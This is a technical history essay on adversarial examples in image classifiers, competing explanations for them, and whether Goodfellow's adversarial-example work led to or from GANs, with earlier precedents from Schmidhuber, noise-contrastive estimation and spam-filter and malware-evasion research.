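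To test whether any disturbance during training would have had the same effect, the group trained two control networks on randomly altered images. For one, $\varepsilon$ was randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and for the other, the noise was drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Their FGSM error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no protection. This is expected under the linear argument, since random changes mostly cancel out and almost never point in the harmful direction. These controls are probably the paper's best evidence that the direction of a change is what matters.

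Szegedy and colleagues got their best results from adversarial training when they perturbed the hidden layers of their network. Goodfellow and colleagues found that hidden units with unlimited output grew their outputs until the perturbation no longer mattered, so it was usually better to perturb only the input. They also argued that deep networks are better placed than linear models to resist adversarial examples, because a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle give a constant answer around each training image and still change its answer between images.

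The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the one-step attack used to train the network. Later multi-step attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), are considerably stronger.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the formula $\varepsilon mn$ gives the size of the shift but not how large a shift is needed to change the answer. A shift of 105 changes the answer only if the original score lies within 105 of the boundary between the classes. The original score, $w\cdot x$, also grows in proportion to $n$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant.

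They checked this by training one linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making either one misclassify 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples, using images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned weights near 0 for the left half and near 1 for the 5,000 pixels in the right half. The two classes' scores therefore differ by about 5,000, and the boundary lies about 2,500 from each. Changing each pixel by 0.007 shifts the score by only 35. Crossing the boundary requires a change of about 0.5 per pixel, which turns the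 right half grey, so a person could not tell the class either. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and a complete explanation must also account for why the boundary lies so close to real images.

The enlargement test is less convincing, because stretching a small digit adds pixels but almost no new detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated pictures, to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. They attacked 192 networks, each trained at a single size. Adversarial examples were easier to make for larger images. For one undefended classifier of seeds, the per-pixel change needed to fool it at the largest size was about a third of that at the smallest. This supports Goodfellow's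 view that dimension matters, although the researchers left open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space or the design of the networks.

Tanay and Griffin call their own explanation boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If a classifier's boundary tilts in a direction of low variation, it can pass very close to all the real images without misclassifying any of them.

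Suppose cats have a first pixel of 0.8 and dogs 0.2, while the second pixel is always within 0.001 of 0.5. A classifier with the score

$$s = (x_1 - 0.5) + 100\,(x_2 - 0.5)$$

labels every cat and dog correctly, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size. But lowering the second pixel by only 0.005 reduces the score by 0.5 and turns every cat into a dog. A classifier that used only the first pixel would need a change of more than 0.3.

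This classifier is linear, and FGSM would easily defeat it, so boundary tilting is compatible with part of Goodfellow's account. Tanay and Griffin attributed strong tilting to overfitting and showed, for linear classifiers only, that a heavier penalty on the weights reduces it. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that general remedies for overfitting, such as dropout, did little to protect deep networks.

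Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear assumption directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces that join at corners, and the paper gives a way to find every piece along a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many pieces, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, would put both images on the same piece. In a normally trained network, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction. Many small pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found that they differed by more than 250% on average.

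That is strong evidence against treating a network as linear between an image and its adversarial version. The core of Goodfellow's argument could still be right, since many small changes to the input can add up even if the slope varies along the way, and FGSM does work. But if networks were linear over such distances, one step would be the best possible attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, therefore count the greater success of many-step attacks as a problem for the theory.

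Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces along these lines. The resistant networks were therefore more linear, whereas the "too linear" explanation implies they should be less so. Steepness may matter more than linearity, since a network that is linear but nearly flat around an image is hard to attack. Some researchers still use the linear view as a working assumption. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), for example, uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is, though Sotoudeh and Thakur's results cast doubt on this measure.

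### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a reason why networks are sensitive to such small changes. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

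It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. It might be a faint pattern of pixels that people never notice but that occurs more often in pictures of cats. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns such patterns as readily as it learns ears and tails, and an attacker can then reverse the patterns.

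In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They took each image, say of a dog, picked another class, say cat, and altered the image slightly until a standard classifier called it a cat. They then labelled the altered image "cat" and added it to the set. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

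| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because every dog in that training set had the same wrong label. A classifier that learned what dogs look like would have given real dogs that wrong label at test time. The new classifier got many right, so the tiny alterations must contain information that is valid for real images. A network could not have learned anything about real dogs from random pockets in another network's decision rule. The result also counts against overfitting as the main cause, since patterns a network had memorised would not help on new images.

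This account is compatible with the linear one. Ilyas and colleagues modelled a classifier as a weighted sum of features, and small changes can add up in such a sum as Goodfellow described. They also gave a reason why the classifier has those weights, which the formula $\varepsilon mn$ does not provide.

They also explained transfer differently. Two networks that learn from the same kind of data are likely to pick up the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features will affect both. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the original adversarial examples transferred best to the designs that learned most from those images. They acknowledged that other kinds of adversarial example exist. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that did not transfer, and a network trained on these learned nothing useful.

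In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a training set containing mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it gave good resistance to attack. This result has held up less well. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a common perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features, but confirmed that networks can learn from the relabelled images.

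### The state of the question in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still do not agree on an explanation for adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues describe the theory of non-robust features as widely accepted but incomplete. They separate adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one network. To tell the two apart, they trained more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an adversarial example also affected the copies.

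When only small changes to an image were allowed, a sizable share of adversarial examples were bugs, while larger changes mostly used shared features. The bugs were also fragile. When the researchers applied mild random crops, rotations and colour changes, the network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time for examples designed not to transfer, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Szegedy's pockets may therefore exist alongside the broad directions that Goodfellow described.

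Non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that they mislead standard networks on some unaltered test images, and that adversarially trained networks do better on those images.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed superposition as a cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features partly overlap and activating one slightly activates others. This interference is normally small, but an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a single target, and their effects on it add up. The arithmetic is much the same as in Goodfellow's linear unit, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

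In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training removes non-robust features because they raise the loss under attack and interfere heavily with other features. This would connect the superposition theory to that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there.

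Salvatore and colleagues instead studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, a standard network's set for a class extended in about 3,060 dimensions, while real images of the class varied in only about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. This agrees with Goodfellow's finding that networks confidently label random noise as digits.

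Across 18 networks, those that were more accurate under attack had sets of lower dimension. The comparison does not show whether either causes the other, and adversarial training could cause both. Even the most resistant networks had about 250 dimensions per class. Nearly all the images the researchers sampled from these sets looked like noise. But in a network that kept 71% accuracy under attack, samples from a few classes with unusually low dimension, including deer, dogs and horses, showed recognisable animals.

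## Did one idea lead to the other?

Goodfellow knew about adversarial examples well before he thought of GANs. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the annotated slides of a lecture, Goodfellow (2018) recalled that he coined the name "adversarial examples" while helping to write the December 2013 paper. His earliest record of Szegedy's work on them is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. He thought of GANs in late May 2014, so he had probably known about adversarial examples for well over a year by then. In his own accounts, GANs came out of a different problem, and he does not credit adversarial examples in either of the two long interviews where he describes how he thought of GANs. An influence is still possible, given the dates and the shared word "adversarial".

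### The going-away party

*Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), published for the art site Le Random, gives the more detailed account. Bauman put the date at 26 May 2014, which Goodfellow thought sounded right. Goodfellow had already handed in his thesis. He was writing a textbook at his girlfriend's house and had no plans to submit anything to that year's NIPS. That night he went to a going-away party in Montreal for himself and Razvan Pascanu, a colleague who was leaving for DeepMind.

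Some of the other students wanted programming advice. They planned to train a generative model by comparing statistics of its images with those of real ones: the average brightness of the pixels, the correlation between every pair of pixels, and the product of every three. Matching only the pairs would not make the images very realistic, so they needed the triplets. But an image of only 1,000 pixels has about 166 million triplets, and the program would have to process them for a whole batch of images at once. (In the interview Goodfellow said "like, a million", which is closer to the number of pairs.) He went through the arithmetic with them and concluded that no clever programming would fit the triplets into a graphics processor's memory.

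He suggested that a neural network should learn what to compare, extracting perhaps a thousand useful features from the images to replace the fixed list of triplets. This network became the discriminator, and the thousand features were its last hidden layer. The other students objected that training one network is hard enough without training a second one inside every step of the first.

Goodfellow tried it when he got home. He had code and settings that worked well for a classifier from an earlier paper. He used the classifier as the discriminator and turned a copy upside down to make the generator. The only new code he needed was a short piece that reversed the discriminator's learning signal and passed it back into the generator. The first run, on MNIST, produced digits in two minutes, and he was in bed within about an hour. He e-mailed the results to the lab and asked who wanted to write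 a paper with him.

Goodfellow has said that luck played a large part, because a new kind of network usually needs dozens of trial runs to find settings that work. He also partly credits the fact that he had been drinking. In a 2019 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he said that if the idea had come to him at lunchtime, he would probably have raised his friends' objection himself and dropped it.

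### Boltzmann machines

The objection came from the lab's experience with deep Boltzmann machines. Goodfellow told Fridman that he and many others in the lab were fans of these models, which are trained by running two processes at once. The positive phase raises the probability the model gives to real data, while the negative phase lowers the probability it gives to samples drawn from the model itself. The lab had this working on handwritten digits but could not extend it to colour photographs, because the two processes did not stay synchronised. His friends expected the discriminator to fall behind the generator in the same way.

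Goodfellow brought up the negative phase to explain why his friends thought GANs would fail. GANs resemble the negative phase, since both involve drawing samples from a model and training something to reject them, but he did not say that he got the idea from it.

Goodfellow was certainly thinking about Boltzmann machines, though. In the June 2014 version of the GAN paper, he and his colleagues compared their alternating updates to a known method of training Boltzmann machines. That method keeps its samples from one learning step to the next and adjusts them a little, instead of restarting a slow Markov chain each time. GAN training likewise keeps the discriminator from the previous step instead of training it from scratch.

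The link is also clear in the slides of a workshop talk that December. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative adversarial networks*, began their case for GANs with the faults of Boltzmann machines. As a Boltzmann machine learns, its parameters grow and its probability distribution develops sharper peaks. The sampler then moves between the peaks more slowly, successive updates become correlated, and learning can go wrong. The speakers then explained equilibrium with rock-paper-scissors and asked whether one could design a game that forces a player to generate from the data distribution. Adversarial examples do not appear in the slides, although Goodfellow released his own paper on them the same month.

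### Could adversarial examples have helped anyway?

Manning's *Adversarial examples*, a chapter of a book on GANs, suggests a closer connection. It describes the two subjects as having "an interwoven history" and says that GANs seemed a leap of faith in 2014, especially to people who did not know the work on adversarial examples. The claim about 2014 is an inference about how the idea looked at the time, and the December 2013 paper that the chapter cites for it appeared before GANs existed.

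Still, it is reasonable to guess that the work on adversarial examples led to GANs. The only new code Goodfellow wrote that night relied on a gradient with respect to the input, as the search for adversarial examples had. Goodfellow had recently helped write the paper on adversarial examples, so he knew how precisely a classifier's gradient can guide changes to an image.

But he could have learned this elsewhere. Researchers were already training generative models by backpropagation, and the June version of the GAN paper cites several recent cases, including the generative stochastic networks that Bengio had worked on. The paper's related-work section covers only generative models and ways of training them. Adversarial examples also would not have answered the objection at the party, which was about whether two networks could learn at the same time.

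The shared name is also weak evidence. Goodfellow chose "adversarial" in 2013 for inputs that fool a fixed network, and the word was in the title of the GAN paper six months later, so it may well have been on his mind. But in his 2016 tutorial, he explained the name of GANs differently, saying that game theory offers natural tools for analysing them. He added that one could equally call GANs cooperative, because the discriminator freely shares what it has learned with the generator, as a teacher would.

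### What the GAN paper says about adversarial examples

The proceedings version of the GAN paper, from the end of 2014, has a paragraph that the June version lacks. In it, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people had "sometimes confused" GANs with the related concept of adversarial examples, but they did not name anyone who had.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" distinguishes GANs from adversarial examples by procedure and purpose. The search for an adversarial example optimises a classifier's input directly, and it is "not a mechanism for training a generative model". The paper describes adversarial examples as mainly a tool of analysis for showing that networks behave in strange ways. The paragraph does not mention attackers or security, which later became Goodfellow's main reasons for studying adversarial examples.

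"Generative Adversarial Nets" warns that adversarial examples suggest GAN training "could be inefficient", because they show that a modern classifier can confidently recognise a class in an image that has none of the features a person would look for. If the generator can get a high rating from the discriminator with changes that mean nothing to a person, training does little to push it towards convincing images.

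An experiment in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* illustrates the worry. Goodfellow and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, started from random noise, and moved the noise one step in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. A single step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. The average over all ten classes was 75.3%. The airplane images that counted as successes, because the network gave "airplane" a probability of at least 50%, still looked like noise. A generator trained against that network with its weights fixed could stop improving once it produced such images, but a GAN's discriminator keeps learning and would soon be trained on them labelled as fakes.

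This is the only consequence for GANs that the paragraph draws from adversarial examples, and it is a reason to expect GANs to work badly. If adversarial examples had inspired GANs, the paragraph would have been the natural place to mention it. The omission is not conclusive, since scientists often leave the origin of an idea out of a paper, but it agrees with what Goodfellow has said in interviews.

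### Did GANs influence the work on adversarial examples?

Goodfellow released *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* six months after the GAN paper, so it is easier to imagine an influence in this direction, and there are traces of one. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that adversarial training minimises the worst-case error when an adversary alters the data, and that this can be seen as "learning to play an adversarial game". This sounds like GANs, but they also offered other interpretations. One is that the training minimises an upper bound on the average loss under random noise. They also compared it to active learning, in which a model requests labels for new examples from a person. In adversarial training, a simple rule replaces the person and gives each altered image the label of the original.

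The method did not come from GANs. The December 2014 paper credits it to the 2013 trial by Szegedy's group. The paper cites three of Goodfellow's papers from 2013, but not the GAN paper.

The two 2014 papers share a practical trick. In both, Goodfellow replaced a slow inner loop (training the discriminator to its optimum, or the L-BFGS search) with a single quick step. This may be a habit he carried from one project to the other. It could also be older than both, since the June paper compares the shortcut with Boltzmann machine training.

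The December paper contains a more specific trace of GANs, in a hypothesis it sets out to refute. The hypothesis was that classifiers might be vulnerable because they learn only to separate one class from another. A generative model has to learn what the data look like, so it might learn to tell "real" data from "fake" and be confident only about the real. This is almost what a GAN's discriminator does, so Goodfellow very likely had GANs in mind, although the paper does not name them.

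To test the hypothesis, the group used the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, or MP-DBM. Goodfellow had introduced it in December 2013 with Mehdi Mirza, Aaron Courville and Bengio, who all later co-wrote the GAN paper. It suited the test because it is a generative model that can classify digits by itself. Many other generative models need a separate classifier to classify digits well, and the attack might then have fooled only the classifier. Others give no usable gradient from the answer back to the input, which makes adversarial examples harder to compute.

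| Model | Error on unaltered MNIST digits | Error on adversarial digits (budget 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| MP-DBM (generative) | 0.88% | 97.5% |
| Maxout network (ordinary classifier) | 0.94% | 89.4% |

The MP-DBM was as good as the maxout network on ordinary digits and somewhat worse on adversarial examples, though the two maxout figures may come from networks of different sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant, but left open that some other form of generative training might help. A GAN's discriminator was the obvious next candidate, since it is trained entirely to tell real data from fake. They did not report testing one. The discriminator would have needed some redesign, because the 2014 version has a single output, which cannot indicate which digit an image shows.

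### How Goodfellow later joined the two

By the end of 2016 Goodfellow was treating GANs and adversarial examples as related. In his GAN tutorial, he listed other areas that would benefit from a better theory of how games between learning systems converge. One was machine learning security, "where models must resist adversarial examples". The others were game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, adapting models to new kinds of data, privacy and cryptography.

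The tutorial also contains a clear case of the work on adversarial examples helping the work on GANs. Deep networks tend to give extreme probabilities, and Goodfellow noted that they do so especially on adversarial inputs, citing his own December 2014 paper. A discriminator with this fault gives the generator bad probability estimates to learn from. He recommended one-sided label smoothing, a technique that Salimans and colleagues had brought to GANs in 2016. The discriminator learns to output 0.9 for real data instead of 1, which penalizes extreme confidence. The target for generated samples stays at 0, because raising it can lead the generator to keep making the samples it already makes.

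Goodfellow and David Warde-Farley, another co-author of the GAN paper, had found that label smoothing makes classifiers less vulnerable to adversarial examples. Goodfellow reasoned that it should therefore help the discriminator to "resist attack by the generator". He was now describing the generator as an attacker, although in 2014 he and his colleagues had taken care to distinguish GANs from adversarial examples.

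In a talk the following year, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) explicitly grouped these ideas into one family. He contrasted traditional machine learning, which minimizes a loss function, with adversarial machine learning, which searches for the equilibrium of a game. His examples were a program that learns a board game by playing both sides, a GAN, and a spam filter facing spammers. One slide covered GANs, while adversarial examples took up most of the second half of the talk.

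The abstract of *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow*, an ACM talk from the same period at Google, describes all adversarial machine learning as involving two or more players, each adjusting its own parameters to lower its own cost. It distinguishes GANs, where the designer contrives the conflict for a beneficial side effect (a generator that produces realistic data), from spam filtering, where the conflict with spammers is real. This is probably the clearest short statement of how Goodfellow came to see the relation. It treats GANs and attacks on classifiers as two cases of something more general and does not derive either from the other.

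By the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow's idea of an adversarial example had also changed. He now preferred to define it as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a real image. He counted his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Under this definition, a GAN sample that fools the discriminator comes close to being an adversarial example, if the generator counts as an attacker. The narrower 2014 description excluded such samples because it required the input to be optimised directly.

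He also argued that researchers must formally define a game before they study adversarial examples, stating which moves each side may make and what each side wants. The game need not be zero-sum. For example, someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock gains nothing from being misidentified unless the lock takes them for a person with access.

In 2019 Goodfellow gave invited talks on adversarial machine learning at two large conferences, AAAI and ICLR. In his ICLR abstract, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Goodfellow, 2019), he said he would survey how adversarial techniques contribute to several new areas of research, including security, privacy and learning from less labelled data. Fridman, who had seen the AAAI talk, asked how such techniques could make models fairer. Goodfellow described two networks, one that extracts features from a person's record and another that tries to predict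 the person's gender from those features. The first is trained to make the second fail. When Fridman asked what games networks could play with each other besides GANs, Goodfellow began with attackers and defenders, the game he said he spent most of his time on.

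## Who had similar ideas earlier?

Researchers had set neural networks against each other, and had deliberately fooled classifiers, well before 2014. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, argues that GANs are a special case of a system he described in 1990. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, who study computer security at the University of Cagliari, argue that work on adversarial examples began about ten years before deep learning researchers took it up. Both arguments are good, but Schmidhuber's early systems did not generate realistic data, and the security researchers had not found that invisible changes could fool the best image classifiers.

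### Artificial curiosity

In Schmidhuber's 1990 system, one network, the controller, chooses actions, and another, the world model, predicts their results. The world model learns by gradient descent to reduce its prediction error, while the controller is rewarded for increasing it. The controller therefore seeks out situations that the world model cannot yet predict, and has to find new ones as the world model improves. Schmidhuber called this artificial curiosity, and its purpose was exploration.

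Schmidhuber presented the idea at a conference on adaptive behaviour in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). A blog post by akmaier, *Five Months in Munich*, calls this the first peer-reviewed paper on a "GAN-style adversarial system". Before GANs became famous, Schmidhuber (2010) also described a controller "continually motivated to create more surprising data". *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) cites a 2010 survey to show that this description predates GANs.

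Schmidhuber (2019) argued that GANs are an application of artificial curiosity in which the effect of an output is 1 if the output belongs to a given set, and 0 otherwise. If the set is a collection of real photographs, the controller is a generator that proposes images, and the world model is a discriminator that predicts whether each image belongs to the set. The correct prediction for a generated image is 0. If the world model predicts 0.3, its logarithmic loss is $-\log 0.7$, about 0.36, and the controller gains by pushing the prediction, and therefore the loss, higher, which is exactly the generator's incentive in the original GAN game.

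The match is incomplete. A world model trained only on the controller's images would nearly always receive the answer 0 and would learn to predict 0 for everything. GANs avoid this by also training the discriminator on real data.

GAN training also labels an item by where it came from, whereas Schmidhuber's version labels it by whether it belongs to the set. In the earlier example, the data has two outcomes, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Both belong to the set, so Schmidhuber's version would label every output 1, and the generator would never learn the proportions. With photographs, the two labels almost always agree, because a generator hardly ever reproduces a real picture exactly. But the proof that a GAN's optimum is the true distribution depends on labeling items by where they came from.

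The two systems also treat unpredictability differently. A controller rewarded for prediction error can keep seeking out noise, which no model can predict, so from 1991 Schmidhuber also built versions that reward the controller when the world model improves. GAN training is supposed to end with a discriminator that can only guess, and a controller rewarded for improvement would get no reward in that state.

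GANs and artificial curiosity both use a contest between two networks, but they apply it to different learning problems. The European Commission's official profile *Jürgen Schmidhuber* credits Schmidhuber with introducing the principles of GANs in 1990–91. This is fair as a description of his work on the contest, but it gives him generous credit for the generation of data.

### Predictability minimization

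The method that came up when Goodfellow submitted the GAN paper was a different one, predictability minimization, or PM. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, wanted to turn each input into a code whose symbols are statistically independent, so that no symbol repeats what the others already convey. One of the test problems had four input patterns and a code of two binary units. This code solves it:

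| Pattern | Frequency | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2/9 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 2/9 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit has a 1/3 probability of being 1, whatever the other unit's value. Multiplying the units' probabilities gives the right frequency for every pattern, such as 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 for pattern a.

To find such a code, PM gives each unit a predictor, a network that sees all the other units and tries to guess this one. Let $y_i^p$ be the output of unit $i$ for input $p$, and $P_i^p$ the predictor's guess. Both sides work on the same quantity:

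$$V_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_p \left(P_i^p - y_i^p\right)^2$$

The predictors minimise $V_C$ and the code units maximise it. With the code in the table, a predictor can do no better than guess 1/3 every time, and $V_C$ is 2. A code that assigns the same four pairs of symbols to the patterns differently lets each predictor do slightly better, and $V_C$ falls to 1.9. In one version of the experiment, the networks found an independent code in seven of ten runs.

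The code units learn from a gradient that passes back through the predictors, whose weights stay fixed during that step. A GAN's generator learns from its discriminator in the same way. Schmidhuber noted that one backward pass can be used to train both the predictors and the code units, since it is "just a matter of flipping signs", but warned that updating both at once could make learning unstable. The problems were tiny, with at most 16 different inputs in the main experiments.

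### "Inverse PM"

One of the 2014 NIPS reviewers thought that the GAN paper reversed PM. PM takes data with a complicated distribution and learns to output independent random symbols, while a GAN takes independent random numbers and learns to output data with a complicated distribution. The reviewer asked whether this was the main difference, and whether GANs should perhaps be called "inverse PM".

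Goodfellow and colleagues replied that predictability minimization (PM) makes a network's hidden units independent. They said that GANs do not require this, and that the independent noise was not essential. They also described the competition in PM as "more qualitative than formal", because each network had its own objective, while a GAN's networks play a minimax game over one quantity. They added that nearly all engineering involves competition between two forces of some kind.

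The published GAN paper calls predictability minimization (PM) the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and claims three differences from it. The 1992 PM paper supports some of these claims better than others.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that competition is the only training criterion in a GAN, whereas predictability minimization (PM) adds a penalty to a network that is learning some other task. Schmidhuber described versions of PM that combine several terms, including one for reconstructing the input. But his preferred version needs only the competitive term, $V_C$, and all the main experiments used that term alone. Their description of PM is therefore wrong for the version that most resembles a GAN.

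Goodfellow and his co-authors also wrote that predictability minimisation is an optimisation problem and not a minimax game. This is wrong for the same version of the method, in which the units maximise what the predictors minimise, as Schmidhuber correctly pointed out in 2019. The distinction was awkward anyway, since GANs trained with the recommended $\log D$ loss do not play a minimax game over a single quantity either.

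The remaining difference is what passes between the networks. According to the GAN paper, PM compares two single numbers, while a GAN's generator produces a rich output, such as an image, that becomes the other network's input. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because PM's predictors also take the outputs of other units as input. But those outputs describe existing data, while the generator's outputs are new data. The reviewer's remark about direction expressed this difference better than the paper did.

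Schmidhuber concedes that no paper on PM proposed using it to generate data, though it could have worked in principle. If you toss two coins that each land heads a third of the time and look up the result in the table above, the four patterns appear with the right frequencies. For images, the lookup would require a decoder network, which $V_C$ does not train.

Schmidhuber interrupted Goodfellow's NIPS tutorial in Barcelona on 4 December 2016, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Goodfellow, 2016), to ask about PM from the audience, and Goodfellow declined to debate it there. Goodfellow later wrote on Quora that Schmidhuber was the reviewer who had suggested the name "inverse PM", and that he saw no significant connection between PM and GANs. He also wrote that he had asked the conference organisers whether a committee could judge Schmidhuber's complaint, and that they had no procedure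 for it. They planned a joint paper on the similarities and differences between the methods, but Schmidhuber wrote the 2019 paper alone.

### Closer relatives of GANs

In 2010, Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a generative model using a classifier that learns to tell real data from noise with a known distribution. In the two-outcome example, if the noise produces A and B equally often, the best classifier gives A a 0.615 probability of being real, or odds of 1.6 to 1. Multiplying these odds by A's probability under the noise, 0.5, gives its true probability, 0.8.

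In this method, the model being trained is part of the classifier, whereas a GAN trains the source of the fake data. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the older method comes close to a GAN if each trained model supplies the noise for the next, which they called "an informal competition mechanism". The older method's main limitation is that the program must compute the probability of any item under both the model and the noise, which is often impossible for rich models of images.

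The nearest precedent may be a 2010 blog post by Olli Niemitalo, a Finnish programmer. He proposed training one network to fill in missing parts of an image and another to tell the results from real images. He did not build it, and the design had no random input, so it would have produced only one completion for each image. The post is probably why Schmidhuber's 2019 abstract dates GANs to "2010-2014".

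Domain-adversarial training appeared in the same year as GANs. It addresses the common problem of making a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as clean studio photographs, work on another, such as dark, blurry phone pictures. The method is like the game Goodfellow described for hiding a person's gender, except that the network learns features that don't reveal which kind of image they came from but keep what the classifier needs. If this succeeds, the features look alike for both kinds of image and the classifier works on both, though it sometimes gets worse on the first. Goodfellow told Fridman that the method's inventors had the idea before the GAN paper came out, then published a little later and cited it. He had no reason to exaggerate their claim, so this is probably right.

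Domain-adversarial training is in one respect closer to predictability minimization (PM) than to GANs. Like PM, it trains one network to represent existing data in a way that makes it hard for a second network to predict something from the representation. In PM the second network predicts each unit's value from the other units, while in domain-adversarial training it predicts the source of the image.

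### Spam filters and malware

Spammers have always changed their messages to get past filters. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and three colleagues at the University of Washington published *Adversarial Classification*, which treats this as a game. They studied a simple filter that adds up a score for each word. Suppose the filter blocks every message with a total above zero, and an advertisement scores 2.5. If "meeting" contributes −1.5 and "thesis" contributes −1.2, a spammer who adds both words lowers the total to −0.2 and gets through, by the same arithmetic that changed the two-pixel cat's label to dog.

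In the game Dalvi and his colleagues studied, each change to a message costs the spammer something, and each message that gets through brings a profit. They calculated the spammer's cheapest successful disguise, then designed a filter that checks whether each incoming message could be spam disguised that way. This filter did much better against disguised spam than the ordinary one. The game covered only one move by each side, rather than continuing until neither could improve.

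Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis came closer to modern adversarial training in 2006, in *Nightmare at Test Time*. They trained classifiers to minimise their loss when an adversary deletes the most damaging input features, up to a fixed number. This is a minimax problem over altered inputs, eight years before *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, but the adversary deletes features instead of slightly changing every pixel. Goodfellow told Fridman that in 2014 he made the first adversarially trained classifier with some resistance to adversarial examples. That claim is hard to defend unless it refers only to neural networks and small perturbations, and even then, Szegedy's group had already tried adversarial training in 2013.

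Biggio, Roli and six colleagues published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* in September 2013, three months before Szegedy's paper. Their attack used gradient descent to alter an input so that the classifier's score for "malicious" fell, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. An optional term pulled the input towards known harmless examples, so that the search would not end in a region unlike any real data. They demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits and on malicious-PDF detectors, some of which were small neural networks. For the PDF files they allowed only additions, since removing content might break the malware.

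Biggio's group also attacked detectors whose parameters they did not know, by training a substitute on similar data and using its gradient. This works only if examples made against the substitute also fool the original detector, so Szegedy's finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks was less new than it seemed. Biggio's attack maximizes the damage within a fixed limit on the change, which makes it more like Goodfellow's FGSM than Szegedy's search for the smallest change.

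Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns: Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning*, released in December 2017, traces the subject back to the spam filters of 2004 and connects the later work on deep networks to it. Goodfellow's own timeline matches this history. The survey also criticises the habit of judging security by the smallest change that fools a classifier, because a real attacker has no reason to stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes.

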